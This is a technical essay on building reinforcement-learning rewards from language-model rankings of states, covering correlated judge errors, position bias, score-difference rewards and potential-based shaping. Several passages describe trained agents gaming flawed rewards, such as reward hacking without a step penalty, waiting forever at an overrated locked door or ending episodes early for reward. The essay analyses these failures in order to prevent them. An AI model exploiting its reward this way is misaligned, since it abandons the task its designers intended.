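| A hundred queries, concentrated errors | 62.5% | 0.0% | 37.5% |

With ten queries per pair, the majority answer is correct on about the same share of pairs for both annotators. But the annotator with concentrated errors produces more than twice as many wrong majorities and hardly any ties. Further queries only increase the fitted model's confidence in those wrong rankings.

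Indirect comparisons can correct a systematic error that contradicts them. In the three-state example, if B is the better state, the fit gets the order right even when the annotator prefers A in 75% of its direct answers. But systematic errors can also be consistent with one another. If an annotator ranks all states by straight-line distance to the goal, its rankings have no cyclic part and pass the HodgeRank check, yet the resulting potential still leads the agent to the locked door without the key.

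### How often language models repeat their errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured repeated errors on factual questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers and checked whether all of them had the same meaning as the first. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while errors that stayed the same remained about as frequent or became slightly more frequent. A larger model may therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but repeatedly querying it would correct a smaller share of those that remain.

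Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. On a science test with four options per question, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched was 0.61 to 0.65 without reasoning and 0.74 to 0.77 with it. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options, they would match a third of the time. These figures don't translate directly to rankings of two states, because any two wrong answers about the same pair are identical. For rankings, it matters more whether the errors keep falling on the same pairs.

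Two studies of language models as judges of text address that question more directly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons many times and found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Random variation is therefore manageable, but the 50-trial verdict may still be wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checked judges against human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each recovered the human preference on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover it on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, at every sample size tested. On those pairs, the judge either favored the other system or was too evenly split for the available verdicts to show which one it favored.

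A correlation between errors reduces the amount of information in a vote. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) express this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. For the annotator with concentrated errors, ρ is 0.625, so ten queries are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.6. The formula measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right.

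Hossain and colleagues applied it to votes by different judges on the same pairs of texts. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Two versions of one judge that differed only in the random seed used for training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

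Other studies found similar dependence between models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

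Most of these correlations are between different models. Repeated queries to one model differ only in random sampling, so their errors are probably at least as strongly correlated, but the figures above do not measure that for rankings of states.

Asking several different models may help more than asking one model repeatedly. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the factual questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. This result may not carry over to comparisons of two states, which have only one possible wrong answer, while factual questions have many. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a less independent panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

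### Errors that depend on the order

The vision-language model Ovis2 tends to choose the second image. This order bias is systematic if the order stays the same, so repeating the query does not remove it. Showing the pair in both orders makes the bias favour each state once, which produces contradictory rankings.

Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from a trained robot's runs and had the vision-language model compare every ordered pair, including each image with itself, for 10,000 answers per task. The table shows the results for the four tasks with Ovis2. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

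| Task | First image chosen | Second image chosen | Accuracy | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1,906 | 8,094 | 59.4% | at most 39% | at least 75% |
| Open a window | 639 | 9,361 | 54.7% | at most 13% | at least 90% |
| Open a drawer | 567 | 9,335 | 47.7% | at most 12% | below 50% |
| Open a door | 1,117 | 8,857 | 48.5% | at most 23% | below 50% |

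There are 4,950 pairs of different images. If the same image wins in both orders, the model has chosen the first image once and the second image once, so there can be no more such pairs than times the model chose the first image. In the window task, that is at most 639 pairs, or 13%. On nearly all the others, the model chose the second image both times, so the two answers cancel.

A pair whose winner changes with the order of presentation gives one right answer and one wrong one. If all pairs were like that, the window task would have 4,950 right answers. The actual number is about 5,470, and the extra 520 must come from pairs with a stable winner. There are at most 639 of these, so at least nine out of ten must be judged correctly. Although overall accuracy is only 54.7%, a small set of judgements is reliable, and showing each pair in both orders would identify them.

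The same calculation gives a worse result for the drawer and door tasks. Fewer than half of the answers are right, so when a pair has a stable winner, that winner is wrong more often than right. Removing the order bias would leave this systematic error, and the fitted potential would tend to assign higher values to worse states.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the votes cancels the position bias, but it also shrinks the estimated gap between the scores. Suppose state b's true score is 1 higher than a's, and being shown second adds 2 to the log-odds of either state. The annotator then prefers b in 95% of answers when b comes second and in 27% when it comes first. Averaging the votes gives 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. This has the right sign but is less than half the true gap. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders, 3 and −1, would recover the correct gap of 1.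 The designer can make this correction during fitting by adding a constant for the second position to the Bradley–Terry model.

The constant would have to be estimated for each task. Müller and Kudenko used Qwen3-VL for their three kitchen tasks. The model chose the first image more often when the robot had to open a microwave (5,436 times against 3,951) but the second more often when the robot had to operate a light switch (5,590 against 3,703).

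During training, Müller and Kudenko show each pair only once, with its two images in random order. The order bias favours the better image about as often as the worse one, so it acts like independent noise across pairs. It does not cancel within a pair, because each pair gets only one answer. The network has to average the bias out over similar images, which takes more labels than showing each pair in both orders.

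Lin and colleagues' prompts can produce a related bias. They ask whether a transition is good, so a tendency to answer yes favours the later state. If the agent can reverse a move, a random sample is likely to contain it in both directions, and the bias cancels. If the move is irreversible, as when a robot falls over and cannot get up, the sample contains it in only one direction. The bias would then raise the score of the fallen state, and repeating the question would not lower it.

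## What happens when the score difference is the whole reward?

How much harm a wrong ranking does depends on how the designer turns the scores into a reward. Lin and colleagues give the agent only the score-difference reward,

u(s') − u(s)

for each move from s to s'. They call the score a potential function, but their reward differs from potential-based shaping in two ways. It contains no task reward, and it leaves out γ, even though their agents discount future rewards with γ = 0.99 in all six test tasks. Müller and Kudenko object that, because of this departure from the shaping framework, the method "can learn sub-optimal policies".

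### The task that the score difference defines

Adding and subtracting γu(s') splits the reward into two parts:

u(s') − u(s) = [γu(s') − u(s)] + (1 − γ)u(s')

The bracket is the shaping term with u as the potential. The rest is the direct reward, u(s'), multiplied by the constant 1 − γ. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the same identity the other way round, writing the shaping term as the plain difference plus a small reward or cost per step.)

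In a task that never ends, with bounded scores, the shaping terms add up to −u(s₀). This leaves

discounted sum of score differences = (1 − γ) × discounted sum of scores − u(s₀)

Since u(s₀) is the same for every policy and 1 − γ is positive, the score-difference reward has the same optimal policies as the direct reward. It is therefore a properly shaped reward for the task of spending as much time as possible in high-scoring states. Depending on the scores, this may not be the task the designer intended.

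With γ = 0.99, the second part is 1% of the score per step. An agent that stays in one state forever collects it at every step, so the discounted total is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 times the score.

Using the score difference as the whole reward can work well if the rankings are right. Suppose that outcomes are deterministic, the agent can stay at the goal, and the scores order all states correctly by the number of steps to the goal. An agent on a shortest route is always as close to the goal as it could be by then, so it has the highest score available at every moment, and no other policy can collect more reward. When outcomes are random, the sizes of the scores also matter, so a correct order is no longer enough.

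A wrong ranking can change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to get the key, go through the door and reach the goal, and the score rises by 0.4 with each step, from 0 to 4. The cell in front of the locked door is one step away in another direction. The agent would arrive there without the key, but the annotator overrates this state, so it gets a score of 3. The table compares three policies for γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

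| Policy | Score difference alone | Task reward plus shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the locked door and stay there | 3.00 | 0 |
| Go to the goal | 2.61 | 0.39 |
| Go to the locked door, come back, then go to the goal | 2.41 | 0.31 |

With the score difference alone, the agent should wait in front of the locked door forever, even though the goal has the highest score. With both the task reward and the shaping term, it should go to the goal, because the shaping terms add up to zero for all three policies.

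The discount factor determines how serious such a mistake is. At γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth 3.82 in score differences, so the agent should no longer stop at the door. The error would change the optimal policy only if it raised the door's score above 3.82. At such a high discount factor, the main danger is that a wrong state gets one of the highest scores. Smaller errors can still make the optimal policy hard to find, because the agent has to accept a drop in score before it can make further progress.

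Other researchers have described the general problem. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress on a task. It warns that naively adding progress rewards can create a "semantic trap", in which the agent prefers high rewards from intermediate steps to the true objective, and it uses policy-invariant shaping to avoid this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that rewards generated by language models without the discount correction carry no guarantee of policy invariance, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

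### Why detours are free and a step penalty helps

Now suppose the episode ends after T steps and the designer does not discount. The score differences then telescope to

return = u(s_T) − u(s₀)

The return depends only on where the agent starts and where it ends. A ten-step route to the goal earns the same return as a forty-step route, so the agent has no incentive to take the shorter one.

A step penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer the shorter route. If the designer subtracts p from the reward at every step, the return becomes u(s_T) − u(s₀) − pT, and with p = 0.01 the longer route is worth 0.3 less. Discounting has a similar effect when progress earns positive rewards, because delaying those rewards reduces their value.

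A step penalty is safe only if success is the only way to end the episode early. Suppose the goal is 40 steps away and a pool of lava, which also ends the episode, is two steps away. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, reaching the goal adds 7.6 more in penalties than falling into the lava. The agent therefore maximizes its return by falling into the lava unless the goal scores more than 7.6 higher. The right penalty depends on the gaps between the scores, which reflect how consistently the annotator answered, not how long the agent will take.

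### What the difference form still gains

Even if the direct reward and the score difference have the same optimal policies in an endless task, the choice between them can matter because learning algorithms do not work directly with endless sums. Lin and colleagues use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small updates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that PPO learns from individual rewards and sums over short stretches, so rewards with the same long-run objective can lead to very different training.

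The sign of a score difference immediately shows whether the agent moved to a better state or a worse one. If the reward is instead the score itself, it may be positive in both states, and the agent then has to discover that it could have received a larger one. Adding a constant to every score leaves the rankings unchanged, so scores learned from rankings may include an arbitrary constant. This constant shifts every reward when the score is used directly, but it cancels in the difference.

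The difference form also gives no reward for lingering. An agent that stays in a state with a score of 3 receives 3 − 3 = 0 per step, whereas the direct reward gives it 3 per step. This matters most when reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose the agent is next to the goal in a state with a score of 1.5, the goal has a score of 2, and γ = 0.99. The agent can stay where it is forever or step onto the goal.

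| Penalty per step | Direct reward: wait | Direct reward: finish | Score difference: wait | Score difference: finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | −100 | −0.5 |
| 1.8 | −30 | 0.2 | −180 | −1.3 |

Under the direct reward, the agent should finish only if the penalty is large enough to make waiting worse than finishing, whereas under the score difference it should finish in all three cases. The equivalence between the two rewards fails here because ending the episode cuts off the agent's later direct rewards. With the score difference, ending in a state gives the same return as staying there forever, apart from the penalty, because every later difference would be zero.

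The advantage Lin and colleagues stress most is that moving between two states earns almost no reward when contradictory answers have pulled their scores together. Under the direct reward, two states tied at 3 still give the agent 3 per step, even though the annotator was unsure which was better.

### Six tasks and four language models

Lin and colleagues tested the method on their three grids, which had zero, one and two locked doors, and on three robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Inverted Pendulum a cart balances a pole, in Reacher an arm moves its tip to a target, and in Hopper a one-legged robot hops forward. Mixtral, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama-3 ranked pairs of consecutive states, once per pair in the main experiment. For the grids, the researchers also used error-free rankings from a hand-written rule.

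They compared three rewards:

- **The score difference**, u(s') − u(s).
- **The direct reward**, u(s'), which they rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **The default reward** of each environment. In the grids, this is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.99n/N for reaching the goal at step n, where N is the maximum length of an episode.

They trained five policies with PPO for each combination. On the grids, policies trained on the score difference learned fastest and reached the highest final return when the rankings came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or the error-free rule. The score difference also matched or beat the default reward on the two grids with locked doors, where that reward made learning difficult.

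With rankings from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither learned reward converged on either grid with a locked door. The networks fitted to these rankings ordered only 55% to 74% of state pairs correctly on those grids. If the errors fall evenly, a network with 66% accuracy misorders about seven moves on a route of 20, compared with fewer than one at 96% accuracy. Each misordered move penalizes a correct step. Querying each pair only once made the problem worse, because there were no repeat answers that could reveal a mistake.

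The differences between the learned rewards were smaller on the robot tasks. The score difference did slightly better than the alternatives on Hopper with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. On Reacher it beat the direct reward and came close to the carefully designed default reward. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that, on the MuJoCo tasks, switching to the score difference did not significantly change performance with the stronger models.

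### Why the direct reward did better on Hopper

With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the direct reward outperformed the score difference on Hopper. Lin and colleagues suspect that their prompt was the cause. Because the robot should move forward without falling, the prompt had the models compare its speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models then favoured going ever faster over simply moving forward.

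Using the score difference as the reward may have added to the problem. If the score measures speed, the direct reward is higher the faster the robot moves, and the robot receives it for as long as it keeps hopping. The score difference measures the change in speed, so a robot that hops steadily receives nothing. One that speeds up and then falls keeps most of the reward it gained, because the fall ends the episode.

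The step penalty makes steady hopping even less rewarding, turning its zero reward into a small loss at every step. Only a large drop in score when the robot falls can then deter it from ending the episode early. GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B may have ranked toppling states low enough to produce such a drop, while weaker models that ranked states only by speed would not have. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it. It suggests that the score difference suits tasks that require reaching a goal better than tasks that require sustaining a behavior.

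### How sensitive training is to the step penalty

Lin and colleagues say one advantage of the score difference is that it needs no step penalty, since ordinary discounting could replace it. But they also call a step penalty "essential", because both learned rewards led to reward hacking without further processing. In the main experiments, they subtracted a constant penalty in every task except Reacher, where they penalised the force used by the arm.

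They then varied the penalty on the grid with one locked door, using scores fitted to the error-free rankings and training three policies per setting. Judging by the legend in Lin's thesis, the flat penalties ranged from 1 to 1.8 per step. Training with the score difference went similarly across this range, but many of the penalties prevented the agent from learning the task with the direct reward. The example of waiting next to the goal may explain this, because waiting there gives a higher return than finishing when the penalty is 1, but not when it is 1.8.

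A second test multiplied the reward at step t by a factor raised to the power t, with factors from 0.95 to 0.999. PPO was already discounting by 0.99, so a factor of 0.99 gave a combined discount of about 0.98. The score difference worked well with a factor of 0.99, a common choice, while the direct reward needed further tuning.

The tests support the claim that the score difference is easier to tune, but not that it needs no tuning. They cover only one grid, with perfect rankings. On that grid, an episode can end before time runs out only if the agent succeeds, so an oversized penalty cannot lead the agent to end it early without succeeding.

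### More queries per pair

Lin and colleagues tested how many queries per pair are needed to compensate for different error rates. They trained agents in the grid with two locked doors, using their artificial rankings, which were 60% to 90% accurate. They varied the number of queries per pair from one to ten and trained three policies for each setting. At 60% accuracy, the average return was 0 with one query and close to the optimum with ten. With more accurate rankings, two queries could be enough for fast learning.

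These errors were random and independent, which is the case where repeated queries help most. If an annotator made the same mistake in all ten answers, the full error would enter the agent's reward, and there would be no task reward to outweigh it.

A second test used real answers from Mixtral, which had given the least consistent rankings. On all four tasks, agents trained on the score difference learned faster and reached higher returns with five queries per pair than with one. They also outperformed agents trained on the direct reward with five queries, and the gain was largest on the grid with one locked door, where Mixtral's single answers had failed. At least some of Mixtral's errors must therefore vary enough between queries for more answers to help.

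Some of the gain may come from having more data. The researchers asked about 1,800 pairs on the grid without doors and 2,200 on the grid with one. Five queries per pair produced 9,000 and 11,000 answers, compared with 2,500 and 3,500 in the main experiment. A network also averages over similar states, so a designer who can make 11,000 queries might do as well by asking about 11,000 different pairs once each. The experiment does not settle this. It also left out the two most difficult cases for Mixtral, the grid with two locked doors and Hopper.

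All four language models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 already ranked nearly every grid pair correctly, and Lin and colleagues note that this left their method little to improve. The results with Mixtral and Llama-3 8B are therefore most relevant to small models, or to tasks as hard for current models as these grids were for those two. They do not show whether extra queries can cancel the errors that current models still make.

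### When one agent helps and another hinders

A ranking is harder to interpret when several agents share a task. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the score difference to this case to address the credit assignment problem, which is working out how much each agent contributed to the team's result.

Suppose two agents must each press a switch to open a door. In one step, the first agent moves towards its switch and the second moves away from its own. If the annotator's answers split evenly between the old and new joint states, the two states get similar scores, and both agents receive a reward near zero even though the first acted well. If the annotator judges the new state better overall, the second agent is rewarded for a bad move.

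Lin and colleagues avoid this by asking a separate question for each agent. Their program describes the same two states once from each agent's point of view, with that agent labelled "ego" and the others "teammates". The language model then judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. In the example, it can rank the new state higher for the first agent and lower for the second. A scoring network turns the rankings into scores uᵢ for agent i, whose reward is

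uᵢ(s') − uᵢ(s)

Agents with the same role can share one network, since the descriptions already distinguish them.

The wording of the question matters because each agent's best move depends on what the others do. If both agents watch each other to see which switch is free, they can hesitate forever, or one can learn to leave all the work to the other. The researchers therefore prompt the language model to assume that teammates will take the best action for the team. The model also needs a description of the team's goal. Where none exists, the researchers derive one from the steps at which a sample run earned a team reward. The team reward therefore affects the questions, but the agents do not receive it during training.

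The one exception is that an agent that stays still gets zero reward, even if a teammate's move changed its score. This prevents an idle agent from getting credit for someone else's progress, but it also breaks the telescoping sum. Suppose an agent's score falls by 0.4 when a teammate leaves and rises by 0.4 when the teammate returns. If the agent stays still during the first move and acts during the second, it gains 0.4 for the return but isn't penalized for the loss, and it can repeat this each time the teammate leaves and returns.

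### Results with teams of agents

Lin and colleagues tested three tasks. The first has two agents, two switches and a door. In the second, one agent heals victims while another clears the rubble blocking the way to some of them. In the third, five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left. Each agent learned independently with PPO, with three training runs per condition. The rankings came from a hand-written rule, GPT-4o, a compressed version of Llama-3.1 70B, and Llama-3.1 8B.

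| Task | Pairs ranked | Training steps | Results with one query per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches | 4,400 | 250,000 | Best possible return with the rule and GPT-4o, slower learning with Llama 70B, failure with Llama 8B |
| Victims and rubble | 2,000 per agent | 210,000 | Best possible return with all four annotators |
| Five pistons | 1,000 | 18,000 | Optimal policy with the rule and both Llama models, slower learning with GPT-4o |

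The ranking of the annotators changed from task to task. The smallest model failed the switch task but did better than GPT-4o in the piston task, whose mechanics GPT-4o had trouble with. GPT-4o did slightly better than the hand-written rule in the rubble task. The rule errs by always sending the second agent to the blocking rubble first, even when the agent is already next to a harmless piece that it will have to clear later.

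More queries per pair helped here as well. With artificial rankings that were 80% accurate, four queries raised the return in the switch task to the optimum. At 70% accuracy, one query failed, but four produced some useful policies. With the compressed Llama 70B, two queries were enough to reach the optimal return in the switch task. The second query made little difference with the pistons, where one was already enough.

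The comparison with other methods is less conclusive. Those methods learned from the team reward, in some cases with hand-written individual rewards added, and did not reach high returns in the rubble and piston tasks within the training time shown. Two of them, QMIX and VDN, which divide the team's expected return among the agents, learned much faster after a few hundred thousand further steps. The results therefore show an advantage early in training rather than a higher final return. No condition used a single joint ranking for the whole team, so the experiments do not separate the benefit of collecting rankings for each agent from the benefit of having a dense reward.

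### Defining a task or guiding towards it

The choice between the two uses of a score depends on what the designer trusts more, the rankings or the task reward.

When the score difference is the whole reward, the rankings define what the agent is meant to achieve. This suits tasks for which no one can write down a reward, for instance because success is a matter of judgement. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a method without environment rewards would apply to more practical situations. The drawback is that if the model confidently gives a state too high a score, reaching that state can become the agent's goal. Further training does not correct this, because an agent that waits at the locked door may already be following the optimal policy for its reward.

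When the designer adds the shaping term to a task reward, the same mistake can still slow learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal if the conditions for policy invariance hold. Müller and Kudenko rely on this invariance to use small models whose rankings would be too inaccurate to serve as the reward.

Shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the task reward is wrong. Suppose the task reward includes the earlier bonus for picking up the key, which made it optimal to pick up and drop the key forever. The agent should still do this if a shaping term based on perfect rankings is added. If the score difference from the same rankings were the whole reward, the agent would go to the goal.

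When the task is to reach a goal, the task reward is often simple and hard to get wrong, such as 1 on arrival. The designer can then keep the fitted scores and turn the score difference into a shaping term by adding the task reward, restoring γ, and setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. Lin and colleagues had a default reward for each of their six tasks but used it only as a baseline, so their experiments do not show how well the same scores would work as a potential.

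## How do the constant, the scale and the discount decide whether a potential helps?

How fast an agent learns with a shaping term depends on more than how well the potential ranks the states. Adding 5 to every state's potential or multiplying it by 10 doesn't change the ranking, but either change can determine whether the agent finds the goal before training ends.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

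Wiewiora's equivalence result explains why. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a move from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm corrects this estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared two agents. Agent A starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term. Agent B starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Suppose they have the same experiences and their estimates have so far changed by the same amounts. A's next error contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because of the shaping term. B's next error contains the same two terms because its estimates started higher, by Φ(s') for s' and by Φ(s) for s. The errors are equal, so the next changes are equal too. By induction, B's estimates always exceed A's by Φ(s).

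This difference is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on how the estimates compare within a state, so A and B behave identically under them. One example is ε-greedy, which picks the action with the highest estimate except for a small share of random choices. The proof requires a fixed potential, so it doesn't cover one that changes during training.

Adding a constant to the potential therefore has the same effect as raising all the starting estimates by that constant. If the estimates start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones. If they start too low, the agent may settle on the first action whose estimate rises. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons (1996) on goal-reaching tasks. With starting values below the optimum, the time an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially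 with the number of states and actions, whereas with high starting values it grows only polynomially if the task is deterministic.

### What the first update should do

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a potential guides the agent from its very first visits. At the start, all estimates equal some value Q_init. The first update raises an estimate if

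R + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

and lowers it if the left side is smaller. An action whose estimate rises becomes the preferred one in that state. Let r be the task reward for an ordinary step, and let s' have a higher potential than s. The requirements are then:

| Move | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From s up to s' | r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init |
| From s' back down to s | r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s') < (1 − γ)Q_init |
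| Staying in s | r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init |

If all three hold, the agent needs to try a good action only once to prefer it.

Even a perfect potential can fail this test. On a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value V∗ as the potential. Optimal actions then have a shaped reward of exactly zero, and all others have a negative one. Agents with starting values of −1 or 1 did not learn the task in 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 0, they learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions tied with optimal ones. A starting value just below zero solved this. (The paper gives the value as 0.01, but its explanation only works for −0.01.)

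### Matching the constant to the task

In a neural network, the starting values are hard to control, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. For every non-terminal state, they set

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

This adds (γ − 1) × b/(γ − 1) = b to the shaping term of each move between non-terminal states. With b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, the requirements in the table no longer depend on r or Q_init. By Wiewiora's result, this shift is equivalent to replacing Q_init with r/(1 − γ), the return from taking ordinary steps forever. The agent's value estimates therefore start at the value of never finishing, and signs of progress raise them above that level.

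The shift was tested on a grid with γ = 0.95, a limit of 250 steps per episode and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the matching values of b for starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, only the matching value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.

The results were less reliable when every step had a reward of −1. If the estimates start at zero, cancelling this reward requires b = 1, which lowers the potentials by 20. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so the agent now gets a shaping reward of about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it has run out of time. Some runs converged very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

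Müller and Kudenko then tested the shift on two standard control tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. They trained ten agents per setting with γ = 0.99.

| | Cart Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole upright on a cart for up to 500 steps | Rock a car out of a valley within 200 steps |
| Task reward per step | +1 | −1 |
| Potential | Higher when the pole is more upright | Higher when the car is faster |
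| Value of b that cancels the task reward | −1 | 1 |
| Result | Faster learning than without shaping for b ≤ 0, near-zero performance for b > 0 | Reliable success only for b = 0 and b = 1, with the best policies at b = 1 |

The wrong sign probably does so much damage in Cart Pole because of the terminal states. With γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole brings an immediate shaping reward of about 100. Balancing for long enough is still worth more, but the agent has to discover that.

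### How large the potential may be

When the agent enters a terminal state, the shaping term is −Φ(s). This should leave a reward for reaching the goal but not for ending the episode in any other way. If reaching the goal gives a task reward of g, Müller and Kudenko show that the potential must satisfy

r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < g − (1 − γ)Q_init

For a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and starting estimates of zero, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. With a potential of 3 next to the goal, the agent's first success would bring a reward of 1 − 3 = −2. With a potential of −3 next to a pool of lava, falling in would bring a reward of 3. Neither potential changes the optimal policy, but the agent would at first learn to avoid the goal in one case and to enter the lava in the other. If every step has the same reward, including the one that reaches the goal, then r = g and no potential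 satisfies both bounds.

Müller and Kudenko's formula for their robot arms, Φ = 0.9 × sig(u) with zero for terminal states, keeps a learned potential between 0 and 0.9. If a step earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and ends the episode, its total reward is therefore at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Their robot tasks end only at the time limit and give a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, so the bound keeps the total reward positive even on the final step if the object is there. If the potential were the raw score u, a score of 5 would turn that reward into 1 − 5 = −4, and scores fitted to unanimous rankings can grow well beyond 5.

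### Small improvements can bring a penalty

A potential within these bounds can still penalise progress. Suppose a move raises the potential from Φ(s) to Φ(s) + δ. The shaping term is positive if

γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s) > 0, or δ > ((1 − γ)/γ)Φ(s)

At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.45, any improvement smaller than about 0.0045 brings a penalty. A negative potential instead rewards small declines. Müller and Kudenko credit *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) with showing that every continuous potential gives some wrong signals of this kind.

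A positive potential must therefore grow by more than a fixed percentage per step, about 1% at γ = 0.99 and 5.3% at γ = 0.95. Multiplying the potential by 10 doesn't help, because the required increase also becomes 10 times as large. On a 25-by-25 grid, the shortest route between opposite corners has 48 steps. If the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along this route, it gains 0.021 per step. At γ = 0.95, shaping then penalises the agent for correct steps once the potential exceeds 0.40, which covers most of the route.

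An exponential potential avoids this because it grows by the same percentage at every step. Müller and Kudenko used one with base 32 in their tests of the shift. On the 48-step route, this potential would grow by 7.5% per step, enough to make every correct step rewarding.

A small improvement is penalised less than standing still or stepping back, so an agent that has tried every action in a state can still tell which is best. But if its estimates start at zero, it can't recognise a good action on the first try.

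### What this means for ranked scores

Rankings don't determine the additive constant of the scores, and noisy answers shrink the gaps between scores. Both affect how many correct steps fall below the threshold. The table shows the number of penalised steps on a 40-step route with γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.9 × sig(u), where the score u rises evenly from start to end. With a total rise of 4, the fitted model gives a 98% probability that the end of the route is ranked above its start. The probability is 73% for a rise of 1 and 55% for a rise of 0.2.

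| Total rise in score | Scores end at 0 | Scores centred on 0 | Scores start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

High scores do worse because the logistic curve flattens near its upper limit, so the potential barely grows from one step to the next. For very low scores the curve is nearly exponential, which is the shape Müller and Kudenko recommend. But a very low constant makes the rewards too small to be useful, since the potential is only 0.00004 at a score of −10.

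No constant makes the shaping term positive in the bottom row. A rise of Δ in the score multiplies sig(u) by less than e^Δ, so at γ = 0.99 the shaping term is negative whenever the score rises by less than 0.01 per step. This is most likely when a route has many steps and the annotator can barely tell its two ends apart. An annotator that compares neighbouring states directly and is right 60% of the time produces a score gap of 0.41 per step, far above 0.01.

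### A flat potential is not a zero shaping term

If all the rankings cancel, every state gets the same score. With the score-difference reward, the agent then receives exactly zero for each move. Potential-based shaping gives a different result. Müller and Kudenko write that contradictory labels move the potentials towards zero, but their formula turns a score of zero into a potential of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With γ = 0.99, the shaping terms are

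- 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045 for a move between non-terminal states
- 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 for a move into a terminal state

With a flat potential of 0.45, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −0.45 however long the episode lasts, so the optimal policies stay the same. For a Q-learning agent, using this potential is equivalent to starting with estimates of 0.45 instead of 0.

Whether this helps depends on the task. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, the optimal value is below 0.45 in states more than 80 steps away. The starting estimates are too high there, which pushes the agent to try new actions. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found a similar benefit on a grid with a reward only at the goal. Subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning much faster and let it outperform a method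 that gives a bonus for rarely visited states. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward is equivalent to using a flat potential of c/(γ − 1), except at terminal states. Sun and colleagues made no correction at terminal states, so their constant can change the optimal policy in tasks that end.

In the grid experiments, by contrast, starting estimates of 1 prevented learning unless the shift corrected them. Those agents had an accurate potential to follow, and the high estimates made them try everything else as well. A positive constant is therefore most useful when the rankings contain little information.

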